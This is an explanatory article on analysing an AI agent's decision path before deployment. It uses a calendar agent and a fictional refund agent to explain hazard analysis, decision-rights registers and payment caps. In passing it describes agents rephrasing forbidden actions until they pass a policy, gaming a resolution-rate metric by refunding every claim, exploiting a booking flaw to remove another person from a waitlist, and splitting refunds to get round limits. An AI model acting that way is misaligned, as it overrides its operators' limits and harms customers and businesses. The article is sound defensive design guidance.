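# Finding risks in an AI agent's decision path before it is deployed

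## What a decision path is and what can be examined before deployment

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and observing the results. A tool is a function through which the agent reads or changes something outside the model, such as one that queries a database, creates a calendar entry or makes a payment. The agent's decision path is the sequence of choices and actions from a request to its effects in the world. Companies use agents to handle bookings and cancellations, analyse business data and write software.

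Many of an agent's risks come from how one action leads to another. A team can look for these risks on paper at the design stage, before deployment, when it can still easily change the agent's goals, tools, permissions and checks. Most of the methods are older than language models. Engineers developed them for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants, where waiting for an accident to reveal a risk was too dangerous.

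### The agent loop

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans on each turn and decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, the result is added to the model's context, the text it works from, before the next turn begins. According to *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent may fail differently from a chat system, which can stop after one answer, because an agent reasons over many steps, keeps state between them and acts on outside systems.

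The path matters because results go back into the agent's context. What the agent reads on its second turn is still in the context on its fifth, when it writes to someone. The basic loop doesn't separate the information an agent needs to make a choice from the information it is allowed to pass on.

Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a small calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It can read the calendar (`list_events`), change an entry (`update_event`) and send email (`send_email`). A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to one the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three, and the user agrees. The agent then makes the change and emails the user's colleagues about it. The email includes details of the medical appointment, even though nobody attacked the system.

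Each step looks fine on its own. The agent has to read the calendar to find the clash, the user approved the new time, and the colleagues need to hear about the change or they will turn up at noon. A reviewer who checked each tool separately would probably pass all three, because the harm occurs only when two of them run in a particular order and text from the first reaches the second.

A check on outgoing mail would sometimes have caught the email, but somebody has to foresee the problem before adding the check, and a second model that screens the mail may fail to recognise a sensitive appointment from its title. Some leaks are also hard to see in the message itself. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists three routes: the agent sends the protected fact, or more detail than the task needs; the information reaches too wide an audience, for instance through a calendar description or a group thread; or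 the agent leaves the fact out but gives enough context for the recipient to infer it. For example, an email that gave only the address of the appointment would contain no medical terms, but a colleague could still work out what the appointment was for.

Restricting each tool separately does not solve this either. The usual security rule, least privilege, is to give each component only the access it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the difficulty to an old one in databases, where queries that each look safe can together reveal a protected record. An assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source disclosed. The paper concludes that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the facts an agent derives along the way.

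*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many privacy violations a check on the final output misses. It gave seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic 62 tasks on behalf of an invented user, Emma, and marked which data was appropriate for the task at each stage. The models violated privacy norms in 24 to 40% of scenarios when judged by the final message alone, and in 82 to 94% when judged along the whole path. Most violations entered through Emma's own instructions or the data that tools returned. For example, an agent looking up meeting times might also retrieve a fertility consultation. The task set is small and covers one user, and the higher figures depend on a language model acting as judge (for GPT-5, keyword matching gave 53% where the judge gave 82%). More importantly, a private item that an agent reads but never passes on may have harmed nobody, so the higher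 figures are better read as a measure of exposure than of harm.

### Loss, hazard, failure mode and risk

Safety engineers have separate words for exposure and damage. They call damage a loss, meaning an outcome that someone affected by the system would not accept. In their handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count leaked information and damaged reputation as losses, alongside death and injury. In the calendar case, the loss is that colleagues learn about the user's medical treatment.

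A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In this example, the hazard is that an outgoing email contains information its recipient should not have. The loss does not always follow, since Bob may already know the information or may delete the message unread. Leveson and Thomas distinguish hazards from losses because designers can control what leaves the system but not what happens afterwards. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, cannot control the wind, but they can work on preventing a release. Leveson and Thomas also exclude any state that the system must be in to do its job. A scheduling agent has to read the calendar, so having read it is not a hazard, but holding medical details it does not need could be one.

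A failure mode is a specific way a step or component fails to do what it should. For example, the calendar service could time out or the email could go to a different Bob, though neither happened here. Whether the disclosure involved a failure mode depends on the agent's instructions. If the instructions were to leave out personal reasons, the writing step failed. If they were only to notify attendees and explain the change, every part of the system did what it should and the fault lies in the instructions. The hazard is the same in both cases, so it helps to write hazards down without naming a cause.

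Risk combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a similar concept, criticality, as a relative measure of a failure mode's consequences and frequency. Before a calendar agent is deployed, a team can judge the consequences of a failure reasonably well but mostly has to guess its frequency. Leveson and Thomas think that nobody can know the frequency before detailed design, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They report real projects that wrongly dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though plausible scenarios led to them. A design-stage ranking should therefore give more weight to severity than to likelihood.

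### Where the methods come from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from military and aerospace reliability work. The analyst goes through a system's parts or functions one by one and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. Engineers designed the method to find parts that could fail, especially any single part whose failure would bring down the whole system. The 1980 FMEA standard states that it "does not apply to software". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to data, models, tools and human organisation, and adds planning and action failures for agents.

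The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the British chemical company ICI, which ran into trouble in the 1960s as it scaled up its plants quickly. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that the company abandoned within six months of start-up. ICI already had a technique called critical examination for questioning management decisions. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, three days a week for four months, and found many hazards that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Crawley dates this work to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968. Lawley published the first account in 1974, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, and an industry guide followed in 1977.

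HAZOP looks for deviations from what the designers intended. A team combines a quantity such as flow with a guideword such as "low", then asks what could cause low flow and what would follow. ICI designed it for large plants in steady operation. Crawley points out that a batch process needs different treatment, with each step analysed as an action. An agent's path is more like a batch process than a plant in steady operation.

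System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three. It is based on Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, which treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system's behaviour so that it stays within limits. She objects that analysts using the older methods look for failures or deviations in a chain of events, while accidents also happen when every component meets its requirements. In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When the cars were carried on ferries in Washington State, the devices worked as designed, and the cars would not restart and had to be towed off. Analysts use STPA to find actions like these, which are unsafe in their context although nothing has broken.

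For the calendar agent, an FMEA of `send_email` would probably find messages that never arrive or arrive twice. A HAZOP team could apply the guideword "as well as" to the intended content and ask what happens if the email contains something else as well as the new time. An analyst using STPA would start from the loss of privacy and ask when sending an email would cause it. A good analyst might find the disclosure with any of the three methods, but it is easiest to miss with FMEA.

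### Design analysis, testing and monitoring

Design analysis examines descriptions of the agent's tools, permissions, instructions and checks. Testing runs the agent on selected cases. Monitoring follows the deployed agent on real cases, usually through the trace, which is the stored record of what it read, chose and did.

At the design stage, the team can still change any part of the agent. Doshi and colleagues mention several remedies for their calendar agent. The designers could forbid any email once the agent has listed events, hide unrelated events before the model writes, or restrict it to approved templates. A simpler change would be to make `list_events` return times without titles. Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser, applied the same principle to chemical inventories in a 1978 article titled "What you Don't Have, Can't Leak". However, an agent that cannot see titles cannot tell a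 board meeting from a coffee, and will sometimes move the wrong one. Before deployment, the team can weigh that tradeoff without breaking anything people already rely on.

Leveson and Thomas argue that changes become more expensive and disruptive as development proceeds, and that late additions usually protect less well. They cite a 1984 claim by Frola and Miller that 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions are made in the concept stage. That claim comes from a report on aircraft acquisition, and it would be a mistake to apply the percentage to software, where a developer can change a permission in an afternoon. It still seems right that many of these decisions are made early. However, starting early is not enough. The Department of Defense blamed the limited usefulness of many failure analyses both on lateness and on analysts working in isolation from the designers.

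Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, add that an "unintended consequence" is one that nobody anticipated, which is different from one that nobody could have anticipated. In their example, a chatbot that recommends walking trails, a systematic analysis identified hazards they say they would otherwise have missed, such as sending people into ecologically sensitive areas. This is a position paper with one worked example, so it supports the claim that teams can do such an analysis for ordinary software, but gives little evidence of how much harm the analysis would prevent.

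Engineers cannot observe what an agent does at the design stage. For a deterministic agent, they can examine every pairing of a state with an action. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not work for agents built on generative models: small changes in input can greatly change behaviour, and an agent that rejects a forbidden action may rephrase it several times until it gets past the policy. Engineers can still establish what the tools make possible and what a fixed rule would block. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of their calendar tools and had software search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found private data in an external email when there were no rules, but found none once rules were added. This is a strong result about the formal model, but it carries over to a real agent only if the rules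 operate outside the language model and the data carries correct privacy labels. It also does not show how often the agent would attempt the leak.

Someone has to run the agent to see how it handles the information it is given. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, ran 15 agents through the same 117 office and household scenarios, with no attacker involved. Twelve disclosed unsuitable personal information in more than half of the scenarios. Among the agents that completed over 75% of the tasks, the disclosure rate, adjusted for refusals, ranged from 14% to 98%. Because the search that generated the scenarios favoured those in which other models leaked, these rates are not estimates for everyday use, and Goel and Gurevych use them only to rank the agents. All 15 agents were given the same information and the same job, so a map of the decision path would not have distinguished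 the best from the worst.

Monitoring finds cases that no analyst or tester imagined, but it often comes too late for actions that can't be undone. For example, by the time an alert reaches the team, Bob has already read the email the agent sent.

### The order of work

Design-stage analysis has eight steps, each producing a document that the next step uses. Three terms need defining. A decision right is the authority to make a given kind of decision, together with its limits and the person who granted it. The goal specification is everything that sets out what the agent should achieve and avoid, including instructions, policies and examples. Accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to explain an outcome, be judged on it and put it right. The last column gives an invented entry for the calendar agent.

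| Step | Document | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Map tools, decisions and effects | Map | Event titles from `list_events` can reach `send_email` |
| Decide which decisions the agent may take | Register of decision rights | The agent may move internal meetings; only the user may cancel one |
| Check the goals for gaps and contradictions | Checked goal specification | "Explain every change" conflicts with "keep appointments private" |
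| Walk through the path | Walkthrough record | When the agent writes the email, its context still holds the appointment title |
| List and rank failures | Failure worksheet | The notification never arrives and Bob waits in an empty room |
| Find unsafe actions where nothing has broken | Safety constraints | No email may contain data private from its recipient |
| Trace effects on connected systems | Dependency map | Bob's own scheduling agent reacts and moves two more meetings |
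| Assign accountability | Accountability table | One named person owns the email rule; another informs the user after a leak |

The steps are in this order because later ones depend on earlier ones. A team has to know which decisions exist before it can grant sensible decision rights, and a walkthrough needs a settled goal to compare the agent's actions with. In practice, teams return to earlier steps, and both the military standard and the STPA handbook tell analysts to expect this. For example, if a team decides after the walkthrough to strip titles from `list_events`, the map changes and the privacy conflict in the goals becomes less pressing. The team also has to add a line to the failure worksheet, because the agent could now move a board meeting without being able to tell what it is.

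## Mapping the agent's tools, decisions and effects

A map of the decision path records what the agent can read and change, who or what chooses each action, and where the effects occur. The calendar agent is too small to need a detailed map, so the rest of the analysis uses a larger example.

### The refund agent

An online shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. The shop and its agent are fictional, and so are all the numbers about them. The agent handles 1,000 claims a day and may refund up to $200. It has five tools:

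- `read_order` retrieves the order, the delivery record and the customer's details.
- `read_policy` retrieves the shop's refund policy.
- `issue_refund` sends money to the customer's card.
- `send_email` writes to the customer in the shop's name.
- `update_record` writes the outcome and a short note into the order record.

Three other systems read those records. A fraud-scoring agent rates how likely each customer is to be cheating, a stock-planning agent uses refunds to judge which products to reorder, and the accounts ledger lists each refund as money paid out. All three rely on what the refund agent wrote, although they take no part in handling claims.

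In an ordinary claim, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the policy, refunds $60, updates the record and emails the customer. These five steps can easily become ten if the customer gives the wrong order number or mentions a second broken item halfway through.

### Drawing the map

The team first draws a boundary around everything it can change before deployment: the model, its instructions, the five tools, the order records and the arrangements for staff to take over a claim. The card company, the customer's inbox and the three systems that read the records are outside. The map must still show what crosses the boundary and who or what receives it first. The team will trace what those recipients do next at a later stage, but it won't know to do so if the map ends at "record updated" and omits the systems that read the record.

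The team next lists the tools, data, memory and people involved. For each tool, the team writes down what it reads, what it changes, which inputs the agent fills in and whose credentials it uses. It also helps to note who wrote each piece of data. The shop wrote the refund policy, but the claim came from a stranger who may want money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every workflow it can enter. The customer's message is in the refund agent's context from the first turn, so it can influence the refund amount, the email and the note in the record.

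An agent's memory is easy to overlook. The refund agent starts each claim with an empty context, but `update_record` writes a note that `read_order` will return the next time the same customer makes a claim. If the agent writes "customer admitted dropping the item" in the wrong customer's record, that note will count against that customer months later.

The people on the map are the customers, the staff who take over claims and whoever edits the policy page. A policy editor may not know the agent exists, but changing one sentence on that page could alter hundreds of the agent's decisions the same afternoon.

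The team then marks every decision point, where the agent, a rule or a person selects among actions, and notes which of them selects. In the kettle example, the agent decides which order the claim refers to, whether the policy covers it, whether to ask for a photograph, how much to pay, what to tell the customer and when to stop. A rule in the payment tool rejects amounts over $200. The team finds other decision points only by asking what happens if something goes wrong. For example, if the payment service doesn't respond and nobody has written a rule for whether to try again, the agent will decide.

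Marking the rules also means finding out exactly what they check. If the payment tool compares each call with the $200 limit but doesn't add the calls up, two $150 refunds on one claim will both go through. Setting the right limit belongs to the next stage of the analysis, but the map should show how the current limit works.

IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. Two agents may have the same tools, but one that uses its own judgement has many more decision points than one that follows a detailed procedure, so a list of tools is not enough to map an agent's decisions.

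Finally, the team marks each action as read-only, reversible or irreversible.

| Tool | Mark | What to note beside the mark |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Read-only | Brings personal data and old notes into the context |
| `read_policy` | Read-only | An outdated page leads to wrong refunds |
| `issue_refund` | Irreversible | The shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse |
| `send_email` | Irreversible | The customer may read it at once and act on it |
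| `update_record` | Reversible for a time | Staff can restore the old entry, but other systems may already have used it |

The marks for payments and emails agree with IMDA, which gives both as examples of irreversible actions. The mark for `update_record` is less certain. Suppose the agent records a second claim that the customer never made, and the fraud-scoring agent lowers the customer's rating that night. Correcting the record the next morning doesn't correct the rating. So for every action marked reversible, the team should write down who can reverse it and how long they have.

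A read-only tool does not change the database, but using it can still cause harm. In the calendar case, the disclosure began with a read-only tool.

### Why nobody can list every path

Even with a map, a reviewer can't check every path the agent could take because there are too many. If the agent can call any of its five tools at each of ten steps, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible sequences. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, working around the clock, would need more than 18 years. Many of the sequences are absurd, such as sending ten emails in a row, but nothing in the basic agent loop rules them out.

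Even this figure leaves out what the agent puts into each call. A refund can be any amount from one cent to $200, so a single refund call has 20,000 possibilities, and the text of an email has no practical limit. A computer can quickly search ten million sequences of tool names, and Doshi and colleagues had software search their calendar tools in a similar way. But somebody first has to define a bad sequence in terms that software can check. This is possible for "sends private data outside" if the data carries labels, but much harder for "refunds a customer who didn't deserve it".

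Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) says in *Introducing the ARC Framework* that an agent's failures are harder to anticipate than those of systems that only produce text, because its possible tool calls and sequences are numerous and depend on context. GovTech adds that an organisation cannot repeat an in-depth assessment for every deployment and configuration change.

A team can avoid the problem by analysing each kind of action separately instead of analysing sequences, asking what could go wrong whenever the agent pays someone and what could go wrong whenever it writes to someone. The work then grows with the number of tools rather than the number of paths. But some harm comes only from a combination of actions, as with the calendar agent. If the agent emails the customer that the money has been sent and the payment then fails, an analyst who studied payments and emails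 separately could easily miss the false message.

Restricting the order of tools reduces the number of paths, but a mild restriction achieves little. Allowing at most one refund per claim still leaves about 3.7 million ten-step sequences. If a fixed procedure requires the agent to read the order, read the policy, refund or refuse, update the record and send one email, only two sequences remain, one with a refund and one without. The agent can still refund the wrong amount or write something untrue. It will also get stuck on claims that the procedure doesn't provide for, such as one that involves two orders.

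The restriction has to work outside the model, like the rules for the calendar agent. IMDA recommends controls that stop the agent from calling a tool, in preference to prompts that tell it not to. If the procedure exists only in the prompt, the other 9.8 million sequences are less likely but still possible.

The team can instead sample the agent's paths by running a prototype on simulated claims and studying what it does. This can reveal behavior that is hard to predict from a diagram, such as rereading an order until the wording seems to support a refund. However, sampling will usually miss rare paths. If the agent does something dangerous in one claim out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 claims has less than a 10% chance of including it, while a live agent handling about 1,000 claims a day would do it about once every ten days. The team would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing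 it at least once, assuming the simulated customers behaved like real ones.

Sampling works only if somebody examines the whole run. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, IMDA's starter kit for testing agents, launched in October 2026, covers an agent's entire trajectory as well as its final output. For the refund agent, checking the trajectory would catch a claim that ended with the correct $60 after the agent had read another customer's order.

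When the agent is still a design on paper, it is sensible to start by analysing kinds of action, because this needs no prototype and covers every tool. The team can then restrict the order of actions around the two irreversible ones, and leave sampling until there is a prototype to run.

### GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, a detailed version of this kind of analysis. The framework is written for central governance teams that oversee many agents.

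The analyst examines a system's components, design and capabilities. Components are the parts of a single agent, such as its model, tools, instructions and memory. Design is how the whole system fits together, including the connections between agents, their roles and access, and the monitoring. Capabilities are the kinds of action the system can take on its own. The framework has 13, including planning, running code and making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools as the unit of analysis because several search services may do the same job, while a single connector to GitHub, a site for storing code, may both read proposed changes and commit new ones.

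For each element, the analyst considers three types of failure. In an agent failure, the agent performs poorly or pursues the wrong aim. In external manipulation, an attacker tricks the agent. In a tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks or is inadequate.

The possible results fall into nine categories. Four concern security: data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access. The other five concern safety: illegal activity, discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation. Khoo and colleagues call these categories hazards, but they use the word to mean the impact of a failure, which is closer to a loss.

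Each entry in the risk register links an element to a type of failure and at least one hazard category. The draft register contains 46 risks with suggested controls. A team picks out the risks that apply to its agent, scores each from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and adds controls where both scores reach the organisation's thresholds. In a worked example of a hypothetical research agent, 38 risks applied and ten of them reached the thresholds, requiring 17 controls.

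The example used thresholds of three for impact and four for likelihood, so it would have excluded a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of three. At the design stage, the shop would do better to keep any risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

In this framework, `issue_refund` is a business transaction. `send_email` is official communication, because it sends messages outside the shop in the shop's name without anyone checking them first. The invented entries below cover each type of failure in turn.

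| Type of failure | `issue_refund` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | Pays for an item that the policy excludes | Promises a replacement that the shop doesn't stock |
| External manipulation | Pays because the claim contains the text "a supervisor has approved this" | Sends order details to someone posing as the customer |
| Tool or resource malfunction | The payment service pays but reports an error, and the agent pays again | The mail service drops the message without warning |

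The published register covers part of this table. Under business transactions, it lists payments outside the agent's authorised limits and leaked payment credentials. Under official communication, it lists inaccurate promises and messages that mislead people about whether a human wrote them. One of its suggested controls would suit the shop well, which is to let the agent only propose a transaction and have a separate controller carry it out.

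A team that looked only at those entries would miss an important risk from the model itself. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* gives the example of a customer service agent that refunds every complaint without checking, because this raises its "resolution rate". If the shop's agent did the same, with one refund per claim, it could pay out as much as $200,000 a day while keeping every payment within its $200 limit. The register lists this problem under the model, as poor alignment with what the organisation intended, so the team has to go through components and design as well as the capabilities that match the agent's tools.

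Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks can remain when capabilities interact. They also state that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically. The two worked examples are hypothetical, so they show how to fill in the register but not whether using it helps teams find more risks.

### Which risks to keep

The four components, three parts of the design and 13 capabilities make 20 elements, and combining these with three failure types and nine hazard categories produces 540 combinations. Some make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the instructions. They suggest, as one helpful criterion, keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. GovTech is firmer on the framework's website, where it tells organisations to keep only such risks.

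The advice is sound because developers who have to answer 540 questions will soon start answering without thinking, and a documented case is much harder to dismiss than a colleague's worry. Following the advice also gives a central team a consistent standard across dozens of agents.

A strict filter would remove new kinds of failure, because somebody has to suffer one before it can become a case. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Before that happened, a designer who proposed "the agent may take someone else's place" would have had no case to cite, although anyone looking at a map of the booking system could have asked whether the agent could change other people's bookings. The filter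 would also remove risks peculiar to one business, such as the effect of a shop's refund notes on its stock planning, because researchers are unlikely to publish papers on them.

GovTech does call for continual updates to the register, which help with failures that have happened elsewhere but not for the organisation where a failure happens first. For a single agent, the team should keep a risk on the list, even without a precedent, if it can describe the steps from the tools on its map to the harm. Requiring a precedent makes more sense for an organisation's shared register, provided that teams record their unproven risks elsewhere and review them when the agent changes.

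### Whether the task suits an agent

The map may also show that the shop doesn't need an agent for some of this work. IMDA notes that deterministic workflows, in which fixed rules set every step, suit some uses better. It tells organisations to weigh the risk of each proposed use against its benefits, and lists factors that affect the impact and likelihood of harm. The latest version of its guidance, 1.5, appeared in May 2026 and was last updated in June.

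Impact depends on how much error the domain can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data and external systems, whether it can write as well as read, how many kinds of action it can take, and whether anyone can reverse those actions. Likelihood depends on how freely the agent chooses its steps, how complex the task is, and how exposed the agent is to outside systems and untrusted data. Version 1.5 added two considerations, the complexity of the whole system and whether an outside company provides or operates the agent.

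The refund agent rates poorly on impact because it moves money, handles personal data and takes two kinds of action that nobody can reverse. Its likelihood factors are mixed, since most claims are simple but every one begins with text from a stranger. IMDA gives no formula for combining these factors and no score above which a task is unsuitable. The organisation must decide whether it can tolerate the risk that remains after limiting the agent, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

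In a case study in the same document, Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored every type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. IMDA reports the money Dayos saved on licences but no error rates, so the case study doesn't show that this division of work was safe.

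Dayos describes every action in its automated tier as reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. An engineer can withdraw access granted to the wrong person, but cannot undo what that person has already read.

Scoring each type of request works better than giving the whole agent one verdict. If a customer returns an unopened item within the refund period, the warehouse can scan the parcel and an ordinary program can send the money. No language model has to read anything, so a persuasive email cannot change the amount. For a cracked kettle, something has to read the customer's description and compare it with the photograph and the policy. A person could do that too, but at two minutes a claim, reviewing all 1,000 claims a day would take more than 33 hours of staff time. If the program handles the simple returns, staff can spend their time on the claims where a mistake would be expensive.

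## Deciding which decisions the agent may take

Once the shop has chosen which claims to give its agent, it has to settle what the agent may decide about them. Otherwise, the agent can do whatever its tools and credentials permit. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, describes this as a common gap in early deployments. Organisations can usually say what an agent is capable of, but often have no consistent way to determine what it may do in a particular workflow.

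### A register of decision rights

A register of decision rights has a row for each decision point on the map, including decisions that stay with a person or a fixed rule. Without those rows, a developer who later adds a tool can't tell whether the team withheld a decision from the agent or forgot about it.

Here are four invented rows for the refund agent. The full register would have more, including one for refusing a claim.

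| Decision | Holder | Delegated by | Limits | Escalate when | Expiry or revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a damaged item | Agent | Head of customer service | $200 in total per order; $20,000 a day across all claims; original card only | The order already has a refund, or the photograph doesn't match the claim | Expires after 90 days; duty manager can suspend it at once |
| Refund more than $200 | Duty manager | Head of customer service | $1,000 per order | The amount is higher, or the manager knows the customer | Ends when the manager changes jobs |
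| Pay again when the payment service doesn't reply | Rule in the payment tool | Head of finance | No second payment until the service confirms that the first failed | There is still no answer after an hour | Ends when the shop changes payment provider |
| Promise something to a customer by email | Agent | Head of customer service | Only refunds that the payment service has confirmed | The customer mentions an injury or a lawyer | Expires after 90 days; duty manager can suspend it at once |

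The "delegated by" column should name someone with the authority to delegate. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to grant an agent permissions greater than their own. This rule is easy to break by accident. An editor who changes "30 days" to "60 days" on the refund policy page widens the range of refunds the agent may pay, perhaps without any authority over refunds. The shop could prevent this by requiring the head of customer service to approve changes to that page.

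If the agent's authority has an expiry date, it ends unless somebody renews it, so nobody has to remember to remove it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines delegation as giving an agent a permission for a set interval, which the owner can revoke early if the agent misbehaves. The World Economic Forum also wants a fresh authorisation whenever the agent's scope, tools or context changes. It helps to plan what happens to unfinished work, since a duty manager who suspends the agent at noon may leave dozens of customers with an email promising a refund that hasn't been paid.

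The Forum's version of the register is part of a longer record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which covers one agent in one workflow. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For actions with serious consequences, it also records why they matter, whether anyone can reverse them, what checkpoint applies, who approves them and where to escalate. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners and is presented as an early contribution. The template is sensible, but the playbook doesn't report whether organisations that use it have fewer failures.

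### What the agent can do, what the rules allow and what the shop wants

An agent's technical abilities, its permissions and the intentions of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) are easy to confuse because they usually agree. The team can separate them by listing specific actions and asking whether the agent is able to take each one, whether it is permitted to, and whether the principal intends it to.

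| Action | Can the agent do it? | Do the rules allow it? | Does the shop want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 for a cracked kettle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay two refunds of $150 on one order | Yes | No | No |
| Change a delivery address | Yes | Nobody decided | No |
| Refund one customer's tenth broken kettle this month | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund an item that broke a day after the refund period ended | Yes | No | Sometimes |

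An engineer should fill in the first column by logging in to a test system with the agent's credentials and seeing what works, since the tool may have more access than its description states. The second column comes from the register and the shop's policies. For the third, the team has to ask the head of customer service about the cases, who may not have thought about them before.

If the first answer is "yes" and the second is anything else, the agent has authority that nobody meant to grant. In the address example, suppose a developer connected `update_record` to an existing database account that can write to every field of an order. The agent needs only two of those fields, but with this account it could redirect a stranger's parcel. The fix is a new account that can write only to those two fields.

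The tenth kettle is harder to find because the agent's credentials and the written rules both allow it. Only a person who knows what the policy is for will notice the problem. The late claim has the opposite problem, since the rules forbid something the shop would sometimes do. The agent needs a way to pass such claims to a member of staff, or it will turn away customers whom the shop would have been happy to pay.

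The rules can also cover what the agent infers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. The refund agent needs a customer's orders to find the kettle, but the shop can forbid it to infer from them that the customer is pregnant.

How the team writes down a limit also matters. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on resources, such as which databases an agent may open, from limits on tasks, such as which reports it may draft. Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits. Task limits are often easier to express in plain language, but a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently from one context to the next. South and colleagues therefore recommend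 structured resource limits as the foundation. They suggest that a language model could translate a person's plain instructions into such limits for the person to check, but they leave testing the translation's accuracy to future work.

The shop can set a fixed rule in the payment tool that refunds go only to the card used for the order. The agent has to judge whether damage is genuine, because no fixed rule can settle that, so the shop needs to know how much it could lose if the agent judges badly.

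### Calculating the exposure

The most the shop could pay out before anyone stops the agent is the highest refund per claim, multiplied by the claims per day and the days until detection. If accounts staff compare refunds with claims once a week, the calculation is:

$200 × 1,000 claims × 7 days = $1.4 million

With a cap of $20,000 a day on all refunds together, it becomes:

$20,000 × 7 days = $140,000

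These figures are upper bounds. Losses would reach $1.4 million only if the agent paid the full $200 on every claim for a week. But the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely a failure is, and it shows how much a change would reduce the exposure. If staff compared refunds with claims every day, the exposure would fall to $200,000 without the cap and $20,000 with it.

The $1.4 million is based on one refund per claim. If the payment tool doesn't add up the payments on each claim, three refunds of $200 on every claim would bring the total to $4.2 million. With no limit on the number of payments, the total has no maximum. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to do this. If a customer asks for $300 for a broken coffee machine and the tool rejects the payment, the agent may send $150 twice because that resolves the claim.

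The daily cap still holds at $140,000 because it applies to the sum of the day's payments. Adding up payments per order is also useful, since it stops one customer from using up the cap. If the tool adds them up only within a claim, a customer can be paid again by opening a second claim for the same kettle.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. This would catch the two payments of $150 if they occurred in one session. But if a session covers only one claim, the history won't include the customer's other claims, so the payment tool has to keep the running totals. The tool must also reserve the money before it pays, because if $19,800 has already gone out and it checks ten $200 refunds at the same moment, all ten could pass.

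A cap can also be too low. At an average refund of $60, a daily cap of $20,000 covers 333 refunds. If the shop normally makes more than that, honest customers will be waiting for their money every afternoon. One of IMDA's case studies shows a way to choose the number. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The shop could likewise set its cap a little above its usual daily total and have a person raise it for the January returns.

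The agent could also do harm that a spending cap would not prevent. If it sends one email per claim, it could make false promises to 7,000 customers in the same week.

### Delegation chains

The shop may later split the work among several agents. Suppose the refund agent starts sending its refunds through an existing payments agent, which can pay suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. If the refund agent requests $900 and the payments agent checks only its own limit, the customer gets $900. The refund agent can now make larger refunds than anyone authorized it to make, even though neither agent has exceeded the limit that its own tools check.

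Giving a delegate no more authority than its delegator holds prevents this. In the World Economic Forum's version of the rule, an agent may do only what both its own permissions and those of the agent that called it allow. For a chain of *n* members with permissions A₁ to Aₙ, the last member's effective authority is the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. For a limit on a single payment, this is the smallest limit in the chain. If the head of customer service may approve up to $1,000, the refund agent up to $200 and the payments agent up to $5,000, the payments agent may send up to $200 for a refund claim. It can still pay a supplier $5,000 when the finance department asks.

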